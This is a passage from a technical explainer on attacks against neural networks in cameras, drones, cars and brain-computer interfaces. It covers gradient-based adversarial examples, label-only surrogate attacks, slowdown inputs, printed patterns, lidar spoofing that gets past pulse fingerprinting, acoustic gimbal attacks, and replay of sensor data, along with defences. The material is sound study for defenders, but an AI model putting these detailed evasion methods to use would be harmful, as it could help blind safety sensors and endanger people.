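and reports a person if s is above zero. The picture (0.6, 0.3, 0.5) scores 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, so the detector reports a person. The attacker wants a lower score, so they darken the first and third pixels, which have positive weights, and brighten the second. With ε = 0.1 the picture becomes (0.5, 0.4, 0.4), which scores 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the person disappears. Changing only the second pixel, the most influential, would have lowered the score to 0.05, which is not enough.

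Researchers often set ε to 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary picture. In the example, this would lower the score by only 0.14, so the detector would still report a person. But a real picture has thousands of pixels instead of three, so changes this small can be enough to make the detector miss the person.

In a real network the gradient changes as the picture changes, so a single large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the method that fooled SafetyCore, takes many small steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

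xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its original value, the clip operation sets the pixel back to that limit. With α = 0.04, the first pixel in the example goes from 0.60 to 0.56 and then 0.52. The third step would take it to 0.48, so the clip operation sets it to 0.50. PGD produces the same picture as FGSM here because the gradient of a linear classifier never changes. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer can use the same method to lower the loss for that answer.

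### How rounding hides the gradient

Both methods need a gradient, and a quantized network does not provide a useful one. In the earlier example, the activation has a step size of 0.05, so 1.36 and 1.37 both round to 1.35. A small change to either value doesn't affect the result, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't tell which way to change the input. At 1.375 the result jumps to 1.40, and the gradient is undefined. Huckelberry and colleagues describe this as a staircase, with zero gradients on the steps and undefined gradients at the edges.

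An attacker can try to estimate the gradient by comparing the outputs for two nearby inputs, but rounding makes the estimate either zero or far too large, depending on which inputs are compared. Between 1.36 and 1.37 the estimate is zero. Between 1.374 and 1.376 the output rises by 0.05 for a change of 0.002, which gives an estimate of 25, although the slope without rounding would be 1.

Researchers call this gradient masking. It hides the weakness without removing it. Whether a misread picture exists within ε of the original depends on where the boundary between labels lies, and rounding does not necessarily move that boundary far. In the three-pixel example, rounding the score to steps of 0.05 would leave the altered picture at −0.2, and the detector would still miss the person. The attacker only needs to get the gradient from another source, such as an unrounded copy of the network.

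Researchers studied masking before 8-bit networks became common on microcontrollers. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) describes two probable forms of it in binarized networks, which are quantized to an extreme degree. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) attributes masking to rounding activations and reports no apparent robustness in networks where only the weights are rounded. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) reports that there was still no strong consensus on whether quantized networks are robust.

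### Apparent robustness in 8-bit networks

In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested ten attacks on networks small enough for microcontrollers. They prepared each network in 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit versions. The three tasks were sorting tiny colour pictures from the standard CIFAR-10 set into ten classes such as dogs and trucks, deciding whether a picture contains a person (Visual Wake Words), and recognizing diseases of coffee plants.

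The 8-bit networks were attacked in two ways. The direct attack used the 8-bit network's outputs to search for an adversarial example. The transfer attack created the example using the 32-bit version of the network and then tested it on the 8-bit one. Before any attack, the 32-bit CIFAR-10 network was 88.3% accurate and the 8-bit one 87.5%.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Accuracy of the 32-bit network | 8-bit, direct attack | 8-bit, transfer attack |
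|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, which estimates gradients by nudging pixels | Scores | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square Attack, which tries random square patches | Scores | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Boundary Attack, which starts from a misread picture and moves it towards the original | Labels | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA, which estimates the direction of the boundary | Labels | 11.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |

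ZOO and the Square Attack had little or no effect when run directly on the 8-bit network, but images prepared on the 32-bit version fooled it most of the time. A robust network would have resisted both kinds of attack. Costa and Pinto also estimated the gradients and found that 88% were zero in the 8-bit network, compared with 70% in the 32-bit one.

Attacks that calculated exact gradients on the 32-bit network did even more damage. One of them, AutoAttack, cut the 8-bit network's accuracy to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.2% on person detection. Another, a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, cut it to 5.6% and 3.3%. The largest change to any pixel value in an image averaged about 0.01. Rounding did remove some very small changes. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that moves an input across the decision boundary, left the 8-bit network with 78.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

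Costa and Pinto conclude that quantization also moves the boundary further from the average picture, so attackers need larger changes. Part of their evidence is that the Boundary Attack's changes grew from 0.19 to 1.38 on CIFAR-10, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. But AutoAttack fooled the same 8-bit network about nine times out of ten with changes that averaged only 0.17 by the same measure. For most pictures, the boundary must therefore be much closer than the Boundary Attack's results suggest.

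### An attack that needs only labels

Costa and Pinto's transfer attacks required a 32-bit version of the target. Huckelberry and colleagues studied an attacker who has no version of the weights and sees only the final label. They imitated the camera sensor with a second microcontroller and read each label from an output pin.

They showed the device 50,000 pictures and recorded its label for each one. They then used these pairs to train surrogates, following an existing method called Copycat CNN. Each surrogate started as a public network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and they trained it for ten more rounds.

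On CIFAR-10, the surrogates agreed with the 8-bit target on 82.7% to 83.8% of pictures. The target was a ResNet, but a MobileNet surrogate agreed with it slightly more often than a ResNet surrogate did, so the attacker did not need to know the architecture. Huckelberry and colleagues argue that this much agreement is enough, because a change that pushes a picture across a decision boundary in the surrogate will probably push it across a similar one in the target.

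The surrogate is not quantized, so its gradients are available. The team altered 1,000 test images using FGSM and PGD with ε = 8/255, then ran both the 8-bit target and its 32-bit counterpart on them.

| Target network | Unaltered pictures | After FGSM | After PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8-bit | 85.3% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 32-bit | 84.8% | 51.1% | 40.2% |
| Person detection, 8-bit | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.7% |
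| Person detection, 32-bit | 86.5% | 75.5% | 74.4% |

The attack worked well on CIFAR-10 but much less well on person detection, the task that matters to a burglar. It lowered the 8-bit detector's accuracy by at most 12.7 percentage points. That drop includes both missed people and false alarms, and only missed people help a burglar.

Huckelberry and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. With ten classes, a picture may be close to several boundaries, whereas a person detector has only one. A yes-or-no answer also reveals at most one bit of information, compared with up to 3.3 bits for a choice among ten. The surrogates for person detection were about 70% to 72% accurate, below the target's 85.6%.

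The test gave the attacker an advantage, because the 50,000 pictures came from the target's own training data. They were the whole training set for CIFAR-10 and about half of the one for person detection. A manufacturer may have trained its camera on private pictures, and an attacker who has only similar ones might get a worse surrogate.

### How long the queries take

The team tried three microcontroller boards. Based on the average time of 1,000 queries, 50,000 queries for CIFAR-10 would take 3.4 hours on the slowest board and half an hour on the fastest. For person detection, they would take between half an hour and 2.2 hours.

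The fastest board took the same time for both tasks because its camera sensor delivers at most 30 pictures a second. At that rate, 50,000 pictures take 50,000 / 30 ≈ 1,667 seconds, or about 28 minutes, so a faster processor would not shorten the attack.

Huckelberry and colleagues compare these times with those of the Square Attack, which would take at least 67.8 hours for CIFAR-10 on the slowest board. They say the Square Attack is 30.8 times slower for person detection, but they calculated this from the CIFAR-10 time. With their person-detection time of 43.9 hours, the Square Attack is about 20 times slower.

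The comparison also depends on how many pictures the attacker wants to alter. The times correspond to about a million queries, or 1,000 for each of 1,000 test pictures. The surrogate needs 50,000 queries in total, however many pictures the attacker alters. An attacker who needs fewer than 50 altered pictures would therefore make fewer queries with the Square Attack, provided the device reveals its scores.

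### Is the weakness specific to quantized hardware?

Huckelberry and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. On CIFAR-10, PGD lowered the accuracy of the 8-bit network by 47.3 percentage points and that of the 32-bit network by 44.6. On person detection, it did slightly more damage to the 32-bit network. The team also observes that the adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures transferred equally well to both networks.

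They base their argument on a comparison with the score-based attacks from Costa and Pinto's study. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate attack did more damage to the 8-bit network than any of those attacks, but two of them did more damage to the 32-bit network. The ranking changed almost entirely because the older attacks did less damage to the 8-bit network. The Square Attack reduced the 32-bit network's accuracy by 82.2 percentage points and the 8-bit network's by only 5.2, while the surrogate attack did about the same damage to both. Quantization therefore interfered with the older attacks, but both kinds of network have the weakness.

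The attacks in this comparison also changed the pictures by different amounts. Huckelberry and colleagues allowed every pixel value to change by about 0.03, whereas this version of the Square Attack changed none by more than about 0.01. A second version changed fewer pixels, but by as much as 0.22, and lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy by 19.7 points. Its total change, by the square-root measure, averaged 0.75, compared with 1.74 for changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 (about 0.03). The two teams also trained their own copies of the networks, which differed in accuracy before any attack.

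An assessor learns more from comparing attackers who have the weights with those who don't. Costa and Pinto used the 32-bit original of an 8-bit person detector to reduce the detector's accuracy to 3.3% with input changes of about 0.01. Huckelberry and colleagues used a surrogate trained on labels and reduced theirs to 73.4% with changes three times as large. The attacks and networks differ, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a burglar would gain far more from copying the model out of flash than from querying it 50,000 times.

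In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the altered pictures digitally. A burglar facing a camera would need something physical, such as a printed pattern.

### Inputs that waste time and energy

An attacker can also defeat a device by altering its inputs to delay its answers or drain its battery. This works only on networks whose workload depends on the input, such as those with early exits, which are extra classifiers partway through the network. If the first classifier's confidence is high enough, the network stops there, so easy pictures take less computation than difficult ones.

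Ordinary adversarial examples do not reliably slow such a network, because it can be confidently wrong and still stop early. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, therefore changed the goal of PGD. Their attack, DeepSloth, makes every exit as unsure as possible:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ − α · sign(gₜ))

Here gₜ is the gradient of the combined loss of all the early exits, measured against a target that gives every class the same probability (10% each for ten classes). The minus sign is there because the attacker wants the outputs to move closer to this target. No exit then reaches its confidence threshold, so the network runs to the end.

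The team measured how well a network uses its exits on a scale from 0 (never stops early) to almost 1 (nearly always stops very early). On CIFAR-10, DeepSloth cut one network's score from 0.77 to 0.01 and its accuracy from 88% to 13%. A variant designed to preserve correct answers cut the score to 0.02 but left accuracy at 81%, so an operator who checked only the answers might not notice the attack.

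Hong and colleagues also considered a network split between a small device and a cloud server. The device handles the easy pictures and sends the rest to the server, which adds about 11 milliseconds each. The device normally sent 5% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, for an average delay of 0.5 milliseconds. Under attack it sent 96%, and the average rose to about 11 milliseconds. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of pictures, the average rose from 7.4 milliseconds to about 11. To get their headline figure of 1.5 to 5 times, they compared the added delay with the 2 milliseconds the attacker spends on each picture, not with the normal delay.

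Eleven milliseconds would not matter for a warehouse camera, but sending 19 times as many pictures by radio could drain its battery faster. However, the attacker has to alter each picture individually, for example after compromising the camera that supplies them. A single reusable alteration was much weaker, lowering the same network's score only from 0.77 to 0.62.

Object detectors first propose many overlapping boxes and then compare them to remove duplicates. *Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the time for this step grows with the square of the number of boxes once that number passes a threshold. An attacker can therefore slow this step by altering the picture so that the detector proposes thousands of boxes around nothing.

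An attack can increase the number of boxes far more than it increases the device's total processing time. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that raised the number from 101 to about 19,000, while the total time per picture rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. It also describes an independent test of four such attacks on seven hardware platforms and 15 versions of the YOLO detector. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or model sizes, so the attacker would have to know which version and size the device runs. When the graphics processor removed the duplicates, the attacks could not produce enough boxes to exceed a delay budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds. One older version could take two seconds when the main processor removed them.

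Developers can limit the number of boxes, but this reduces the work of removing duplicates only if the limit applies before the boxes are compared. Gu and colleagues point out that a common default, which keeps at most 300 detections, applies afterwards. It does help later stages, such as software that tracks objects from one picture to the next, but false objects can still accumulate there. On an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, an edge computer, one attack increased the average number of tracked objects from 20.5 to 1,678 and the tracking time from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds. It also ruined tracking accuracy, so the operator would probably notice something was wrong.

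These attacks affect plain image classifiers much less. Gu and colleagues report that a later test on classifiers could not reproduce the original results. In that test, inputs designed to increase the number of non-zero activations raised energy use by at most about 3%. A slowdown matters only if the device lacks the spare time to absorb it. If a camera takes one picture a second and needs 405 milliseconds to classify each, its inference time could double without causing it to miss any.

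### Adversarial training and its price

In adversarial training, developers attack their own network while they train it. Wang and colleagues give the standard objective, which in simplified notation is

minimize over θ: average of [ maximum over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, f for the network, and y for the correct label. No change in δ may exceed ε. For each training picture, the developer uses an attack such as PGD to find a harmful alteration, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered picture correctly. With ten PGD steps, each picture needs about eleven passes of training calculations instead of one. The finished network is no larger or slower, which makes the method attractive for microcontrollers.

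Costa and Pinto lacked the exact gradients needed to train the quantized networks this way, so they trained the 32-bit versions and quantized them afterwards. The protection survived quantization. AutoAttack had reduced the original 8-bit CIFAR-10 network to 9.8% accuracy, but the retrained one kept 73.2%. On person detection, the attack no longer had practically any effect. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which can increase its changes to an input until it succeeds, still reduced the retrained networks to 18.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.6% on person detection, but its total changes had to be more than twice as large as before.

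The price was lower accuracy on ordinary pictures:

| 8-bit network | Normal training | Adversarial training with PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 81.8% |
| Person detection | 91.0% | 78.5% |
| Coffee plant diseases | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The person detector went from 9 mistakes per 100 pictures to more than 21. Huckelberry and colleagues' unprotected detector made about 27 mistakes per 100 under their label-only attack. A manufacturer that added the protection only to stop that attack would therefore accept nearly as many mistakes in everyday use as the attack would cause. The protection is more worthwhile if attackers are likely to obtain the weights, since they can then make an unprotected detector wrong almost every time. The loss of accuracy also depends on the task, since Costa and Pinto lost only one percentage point when they used the same type of network for the coffee plants.

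The researchers also tried feature squeezing, which reduces the number of colour levels and smooths neighbouring pixels before inference. It lowered the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered pictures to 83.0%, but kept accuracy above 70% under every attack they tried. However, they had calculated the altered pictures without accounting for the defence. An attacker who has read the firmware could include the squeezing in the calculation. The smoothing also needs a microcontroller with suitable signal-processing or floating-point hardware.

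Adversarial training gives mixed results against slowdowns. Wang and colleagues adapted it to object detectors by concentrating on the background, where false boxes appear most easily. This raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 pictures a second on a Jetson Orin NX. Hong and colleagues found that, in networks with early exits, standard adversarial training with PGD raised the exit score under attack from 0.01 to only 0.33, while normal accuracy fell from 89% to 72%. They suggest flagging users whose inputs bypass the early exits unusually often. If a camera sends its difficult pictures to a server, the server's operator can already count them.

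## Manipulating what the sensor records

An image that fools a network as a digital file often fails to do so when printed and held in front of a camera. Attackers who cannot feed files to the device can change the scene, send misleading light, sound or radio waves to the sensor, or tamper with the data between the sensor and the processor.

### Why printed patterns fail

A burglar in a printed shirt controls only the pixels that the shirt covers, and their number changes with the burglar's distance from the camera. If the warehouse camera has a 60-degree field of view and takes pictures 96 pixels wide, a printed panel 40 centimetres across is about 17 pixels wide in the picture at 2 metres but only 4 at 8 metres. At 8 metres, each pixel averages the light from almost 10 centimetres of cloth, so the camera records no finer detail.

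The panel also looks narrower when the burglar turns, and it creases when they move. Printers can't reproduce every colour on a screen. Lamps and sunlight change the colours further, the lens blurs the image and the sensor adds noise. The firmware may then crop, rescale or compress the picture. Any of these steps can alter a pixel by more than the 8/255 that digital attacks often allow. Attackers who work with physical objects therefore usually drop that limit. They change a small part of the scene as strongly as they like and accept that people can see it.

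### Expectation over transformation

To make a pattern sturdier, attackers optimize it for many simulated views at once. This method is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues published in 2018. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, used it to design an umbrella that misleads drones. In simplified notation, their objective is

minimize over A: average over T of [ w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + … ]

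A is the printed pattern, the only thing the attacker can adjust. T is a random combination of changes the pattern might undergo between the printer and the network. Xie and colleagues tilted the simulated umbrella by up to 5 degrees, rotated it by up to 20 degrees, added noise, and varied the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.

Each L is a loss that measures how far the result is from something the attacker wants. One loss is small when the tracking network places its box where the attacker wants it, and another when the network gives that box a high confidence score. A third is small when neighbouring points of the pattern have similar colours, which makes the pattern easier to print. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on set how much each loss counts. At each optimization step, the attacker samples random transformations, calculates the gradient under them and adjusts the pattern.

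Averaging across views can reverse an attacker's decision. Suppose that brightening one spot on a shirt lowers the person score by 4 points from the front but raises it by 6 from the side. An attacker who considers only the front view brightens the spot. If both views are equally likely, brightening the spot raises the score by 1 point on average, so an attacker who considers both views darkens it instead.

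The method covers only the variation that the attacker simulated, so a pattern optimized for tilts of 5 degrees may fail at 40. Designing a pattern for many views can also make it less effective in each one, because it cannot outperform the best pattern for that view alone.

### Changing the scene

An attacker may need only a printer to change the scene, but usually doesn't know the target model and has to hope that a pattern computed on a surrogate model will also work on the target.

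Stickers designed to stop neural networks from recognizing traffic signs rarely worked in a test of cars on the US market. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) put such stickers on stop signs and speed-limit signs on the roof of a car park, then drove four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years towards them. The stickers came from three published attacks, each computed on two public detectors. None of the original teams had released code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks and checked that they worked about as well as the originals, or better, on the original surrogate models.

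Not every car recognized both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector. In two of them, both involving a stop sign and the same car, the attack hid the sign in all three runs. In the other 28, it failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to unfamiliar models.

Part of the explanation may be that three of the four cars stored a detected sign until they had passed it. The team showed them a sign for one second, removed it, waited a minute and then drove past the spot. The cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the sticker has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. Forging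 a sign is easier, because one detection is enough. A fake with a 10% chance of working at each moment succeeds in 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of approaches. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results in this way, some attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

Storage does not explain the differences between the cars. The car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign detection, while the car that failed twice did store stop signs. The models must therefore differ in how well they resist attack, and an average over several products is a poor guide to any one of them. Some stickers fooled the vulnerable car in every run. The tests took place at 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons. At road speed, a car would have less time to detect the sign, which could help the attacker.

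Drones that follow a person offer another target, the distance they keep. Many of them hold this distance by keeping the box around the person at a constant size. If the box shrinks, the drone moves closer, as it would if the person had walked away. Xie and colleagues printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes the tracking network draw its box around a small part of the umbrella instead of the whole person. The drone then approaches to a distance of

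d = λ × r × d₀

Here d₀ is the original distance, λ is the size of the umbrella relative to the person, and r is the size of the box relative to the umbrella. With an umbrella 0.6 times the person's height and a box half the umbrella's size, a drone that started at 12 metres would stop at 0.6 × 0.5 × 12 = 3.6 metres.

The team flew three commercial drones ten times each without knowing their models. The DJI Mini 4 Pro, starting at 12 metres, came within 9 metres in 60% of flights and within 6 metres in 30%. Nine metres is within range of a net gun, which the team used to capture a drone. The smaller DJI Neo and HoverAir X1, which follow at about 2 metres, crashed in 60% and 80% of flights.

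These results are more informative than the 100% success rate that Xie and colleagues report for attackers who know the model. In that experiment, a person carried the drone forward by hand until the box regained its original size. The starting distances ran from 6 to 12 metres, so some trials began inside the 9-metre range that counted as a capture.

Only one of the team's umbrellas fooled the commercial drones, and its pattern resembled a standing person, so it was partly a decoy. A plain photograph of the target printed on the umbrella worked fairly well in the team's video tests. Its success rate, averaged over stricter and looser definitions of a shrunken box, was 36.0%, against 53.6% for the best computed patterns. The photograph did much worse with a new person in a new place, scoring 12.6% against 34.0%. A burglar who knows nothing about a camera's model could still try a decoy or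 camouflage.

An odd pattern may not attract attention. In a survey of 200 Americans, 5.9% found the umbrella's design suspicious, and 78.6% saw nothing unusual in carrying an umbrella on a dry day.

### Sending false energy to the sensor

An attacker can also aim energy at the sensor itself. Blinding the sensor, as the burglar's lamp does, takes little knowledge. Making it record an object that isn't there takes more, because the false signal must arrive with the right shape and timing.

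A lidar measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their echoes, as Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. If an echo arrives after 200 nanoseconds, the light has travelled 60 metres, so the object is 30 metres away. An attacker can send false echoes from a distance, without touching the sensor or its data connection.

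Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, spoofed the lidar of a car approaching at up to 60 kilometres per hour. They placed their device 2 metres from the lane on a private test road and began the attack when the car was about 110 metres away. An infrared camera located the lidar by its laser light, and a motor kept the attacking lasers pointed at it. The device cost about $2,300, plus $11,400 of laboratory equipment and a laptop. The team thinks cheaper parts could replace much of that additional equipment.

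Their removal attack fires pulses so rapidly that they drown out the real echoes. The lidar records scattered points where a pedestrian is standing, and the detector misses the pedestrian. Some newer lidars use a safeguard called pulse fingerprinting, which appears to send pulses in pairs with a varying gap and accept only echoes with the same gap. Sato and colleagues got past it by firing even faster, so that some pulses matched the gap by chance. Firing that fast would normally overheat the laser, so they fired only while the lidar was scanning the pedestrian's direction.

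The table shows how often each lidar's detector missed the pedestrian while the attacked car travelled at 60 kilometres per hour. The two lidars used different detectors.

| Distance to the pedestrian | No fingerprinting, no attack | No fingerprinting, attack | Fingerprinting, no attack | Fingerprinting, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
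| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Sato and colleagues estimate that a car at this speed needs 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time. The car covers about 17 metres a second, so if it first detects the pedestrian at 30 metres, it has 0.6 seconds to start braking. The attack on the lidar without fingerprinting would therefore leave almost no margin. Against the lidar with fingerprinting, the attack clearly worked beyond 30 metres, but between 20 and 30 metres it made no visible difference because the detector missed the pedestrian just as often without it.

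Forging objects worked only on an older lidar with a predictable scan. The team timed false echoes to create a ghost wall in front of the car, which reached about 1,000 points at a distance of 20 to 30 metres. Newer lidars randomise the timing of their pulses, which prevents this kind of forgery but not the removal attack.

The high-speed tests measured only detection. To test the effect on driving, the team used a small vehicle controlled by Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system. At 15 kilometres per hour, the vehicle stopped in front of the ghost wall and stayed there until the attack ended. In the removal test, at 5 kilometres per hour, it drove into an inflatable car. The ghost wall deceives the lidar, while removal blinds it in one direction. The blinding caused the collision because the driving software interpreted missing points as an empty road.

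An attacker can use flat mirrors, without any electronics, to add objects to a lidar's data or remove them. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that such mirrors disrupted Autoware's object detection and caused hazardous driving in tests that relied on a simulator.

Sound can interfere with a camera by moving it. A drone's camera usually hangs in a gimbal, a motorized mount that keeps it steady. The gimbal measures rotation with a gyroscope, a chip containing a tiny vibrating weight. Sound near the weight's natural frequency shakes it, so the gyroscope registers a rotation that never happened and the gimbal turns the camera to correct for it. The vibration is too fast for the motors to follow, but the gimbal reads the gyroscope only at intervals, which makes the vibration appear slow. For example, a vibration of 20,010 cycles a second, measured 1,000 times a second, looks like one of 10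 cycles a second.

*Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) used sound to move drones' cameras and make the drones follow the wrong person. The team first tested an identical gimbal to learn how it responds to different sounds. During the attack, they reversed the sound wave whenever the camera began to drift the wrong way. Tracking software is designed for people who move only slightly between pictures, so a sudden drift can make it switch to somebody standing nearby. The team also used expectation over transformation, averaging over several paths that the two people might take.

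They report that in 110 physical trials, 100 on a bench and 10 in flight, the tracker switched to the wrong person 79.1% of the time and either switched or lost its target 95.5% of the time. In flight, against a commercial drone's own tracking software, the attack deceived the drone into switching targets in 60% of trials and defeated it by making it lose the target in another 20%. The flying drone carried the attackers' sound source and motion sensor on its gimbal, so an attacker would need access to the drone beforehand, for example during maintenance. A loudspeaker that did not touch the drone worked about as well on the bench, but the team did not try it in flight.

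Radio waves can reach a sensor's circuits directly. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used electromagnetic interference to disturb a lidar's receiver, its internal monitoring sensors and the parts that steer its beam. In *Brain-Hack*, Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023) used radio waves to inject false brain waves into an electroencephalography (EEG) device, which measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. They warn that such an attack could cause a wrong diagnosis or false commands.

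### Replaying or substituting data on the link

An attacker who reaches the connection between the sensor and the processor can bypass the optics. They could open the warehouse camera, record its pictures of an empty yard one night and play them back during the burglary the next. This requires no gradients or knowledge of the model, because the network correctly detects nobody in the recording. They could also send adversarial examples, since every pixel would arrive exactly as calculated.

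An attacker can replace the sensor with a second microcontroller, as Huckelberry and colleagues did in their tests. The microcontroller must reproduce the real sensor's data format and timing, and the recording it plays must suit the situation. A guard who checked the pictures would notice a sunny yard at midnight, although a person detector would not flag it. The main obstacle is reaching the wires without setting off an alarm.

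In a brain-computer interface, an EEG headset sends its readings by radio to a computer, where a trained model turns them into commands for a cursor, a wheelchair or a robotic arm. In *NERVE Attacks*, Tarkhani, Madhavapeddy and colleagues (2026) found 17 new ways to attack such systems. They recorded a user's brain activity and replayed it over the wireless link, repeating the command without the user's knowledge. They also synthesized signals that the model accepted, which required no recording of the user.

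*Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes attacks on the brain-computer game from the 2024 CYBATHLON, a competition for assistive technology. The game's three tasks are moving a cursor, steering a wheelchair and operating an ice machine with a robotic arm. The team reports taking over all three in about 8 seconds, using plain replay, altered replay and synthesized signals. In the ice-machine task, a wrong classification tipped the robotic arm over.

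Another of their attacks delays the signal by a fraction of a second. The model examines a fixed stretch of time, so the delay can move the informative part outside it while the readings remain genuine. Madhavapeddy says that some of these attacks, including this one, have no published protection. The team also found that large language models can supply the physiological details needed to forge a signal, so the attacker does not need to know neuroscience.

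### Consistency checks

Real people and objects move smoothly and keep roughly the same shape, so software can raise an alarm when a detection jumps or changes shape suddenly between frames. Xie and colleagues tested their umbrella patterns against two such checks on recorded video. They then added a loss for each check to their objective, so that the pattern also produced a plausible bounding box or a human-like pose.

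| Check | What it examines | Alarms without an attack | Alarms under the basic attack | Alarms under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | Shape and movement of the box over ten pictures | 0.7% | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | Agreement with a second detector, and the person's pose | 3.7% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

The adapted attack almost completely evaded PercepGuard. VOGUES still raised an alarm about half the time, but it also raised one 66.3% of the time when the person held an ordinary umbrella, so an operator could not use it to tell the two apart. A third check, VisionGuard, looks for abrupt changes in the drone's own movement. The attack evaded it at every alarm threshold tried, though this was tested on only one simulated attack sequence.

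These adapted attacks required full knowledge of the tracking network, and the team did not try them on the commercial drones. A consistency check may therefore still catch a burglar who relies on a surrogate and does not know about the check. Attackers who know about it can design their pattern to evade it with little loss of effectiveness. For the most vulnerable network, the pattern's average score fell only from 78.7% to 76.8% when the attack included the loss for PercepGuard, and to 69.4% with the loss for VOGUES.

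More sophisticated tracking did not help against sound either. In simulation, Li and colleagues attacked one tracker designed to ignore similar-looking objects and another designed to compensate for camera movement. Both switched to the wrong person more often than simpler trackers of the same type, partly because they kept tracking in cases where the simpler ones lost the target. Taking 60 pictures a second instead of 30 made the attack succeed less often, because the camera moves half as far between pictures.

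### Several sensors

Combining sensors, known as sensor fusion, can force an attacker to fool more than one of them, depending on how the device combines their results. Suppose the warehouse has a motion detector as well as the camera. If either can trigger the alarm, a burglar has to evade both, but somebody who wants to exhaust the guard with false alarms needs to fool only one. If both must detect an intruder before the alarm sounds, the burglar needs to evade only one.

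Cars have a similar problem when one sensor outweighs the others. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces attacks from the sensor to the car's behaviour, and several of the lidar attacks it covers affect driving only if the car relies mainly on lidar. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes how a roadside laser can mislead a vehicle about its own position, but assumes that the vehicle uses lidar alone. Sato and colleagues' vehicle also detected obstacles by lidar, so its collision is weak evidence that a car would crash if it checked the same stretch of road with a camera or radar.

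Adding more lidars may help less than adding a different type of sensor. Lidars interfere with one another where their scans overlap, so Sato and colleagues expect most cars to cover each area with only one. They also think an attacker could run several devices at once without great technical difficulty. This weakens the proposal in Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, which compares a car's scan with those of its neighbours and assumes an attacker can target only one vehicle at a time. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

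A device can also check whether its sensor is working. Sato and colleagues think that software could easily recognize the random points left by their removal attack, and they suggest that a car should then slow down. Similarly, a camera could sound the alarm if its picture turned white. The camera still couldn't see, but a burglar who blinded it with a lamp would alert the guard. Such checks would also catch accidents, because an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure as a hostile laser, as Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From bits to atoms*.

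### Authenticating the sensor's data

To stop replay on the wire, the sensor can attach to each picture a code calculated from the picture, a counter and a secret key. The processor rejects any picture with a wrong code or an old counter value. Encryption without a counter is not enough, because an attacker can record encrypted pictures and replay them without reading them. The sensor needs hardware that can calculate the codes and protect the key, which a cheap camera chip may lack.

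Authentication protects a recording only after the sensor has made it, so a camera would sign a picture of the printed umbrella like any other. Pulse fingerprinting also checks the light itself, but lidar makers can strengthen it only so far. A more elaborate code needs more pulses, and Sato and colleagues point out that doubling the pulses doubles the laser power, which could harm people's eyes. If the maker keeps the total power the same, the lidar's range falls.

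## Replacing or editing the stored model

Even if the warehouse camera authenticates every picture from its sensor, an attacker who can write to its storage can change the network that analyzes those pictures so that it fails to detect a burglar in ordinary clothes.

### Why the model file is an attractive target

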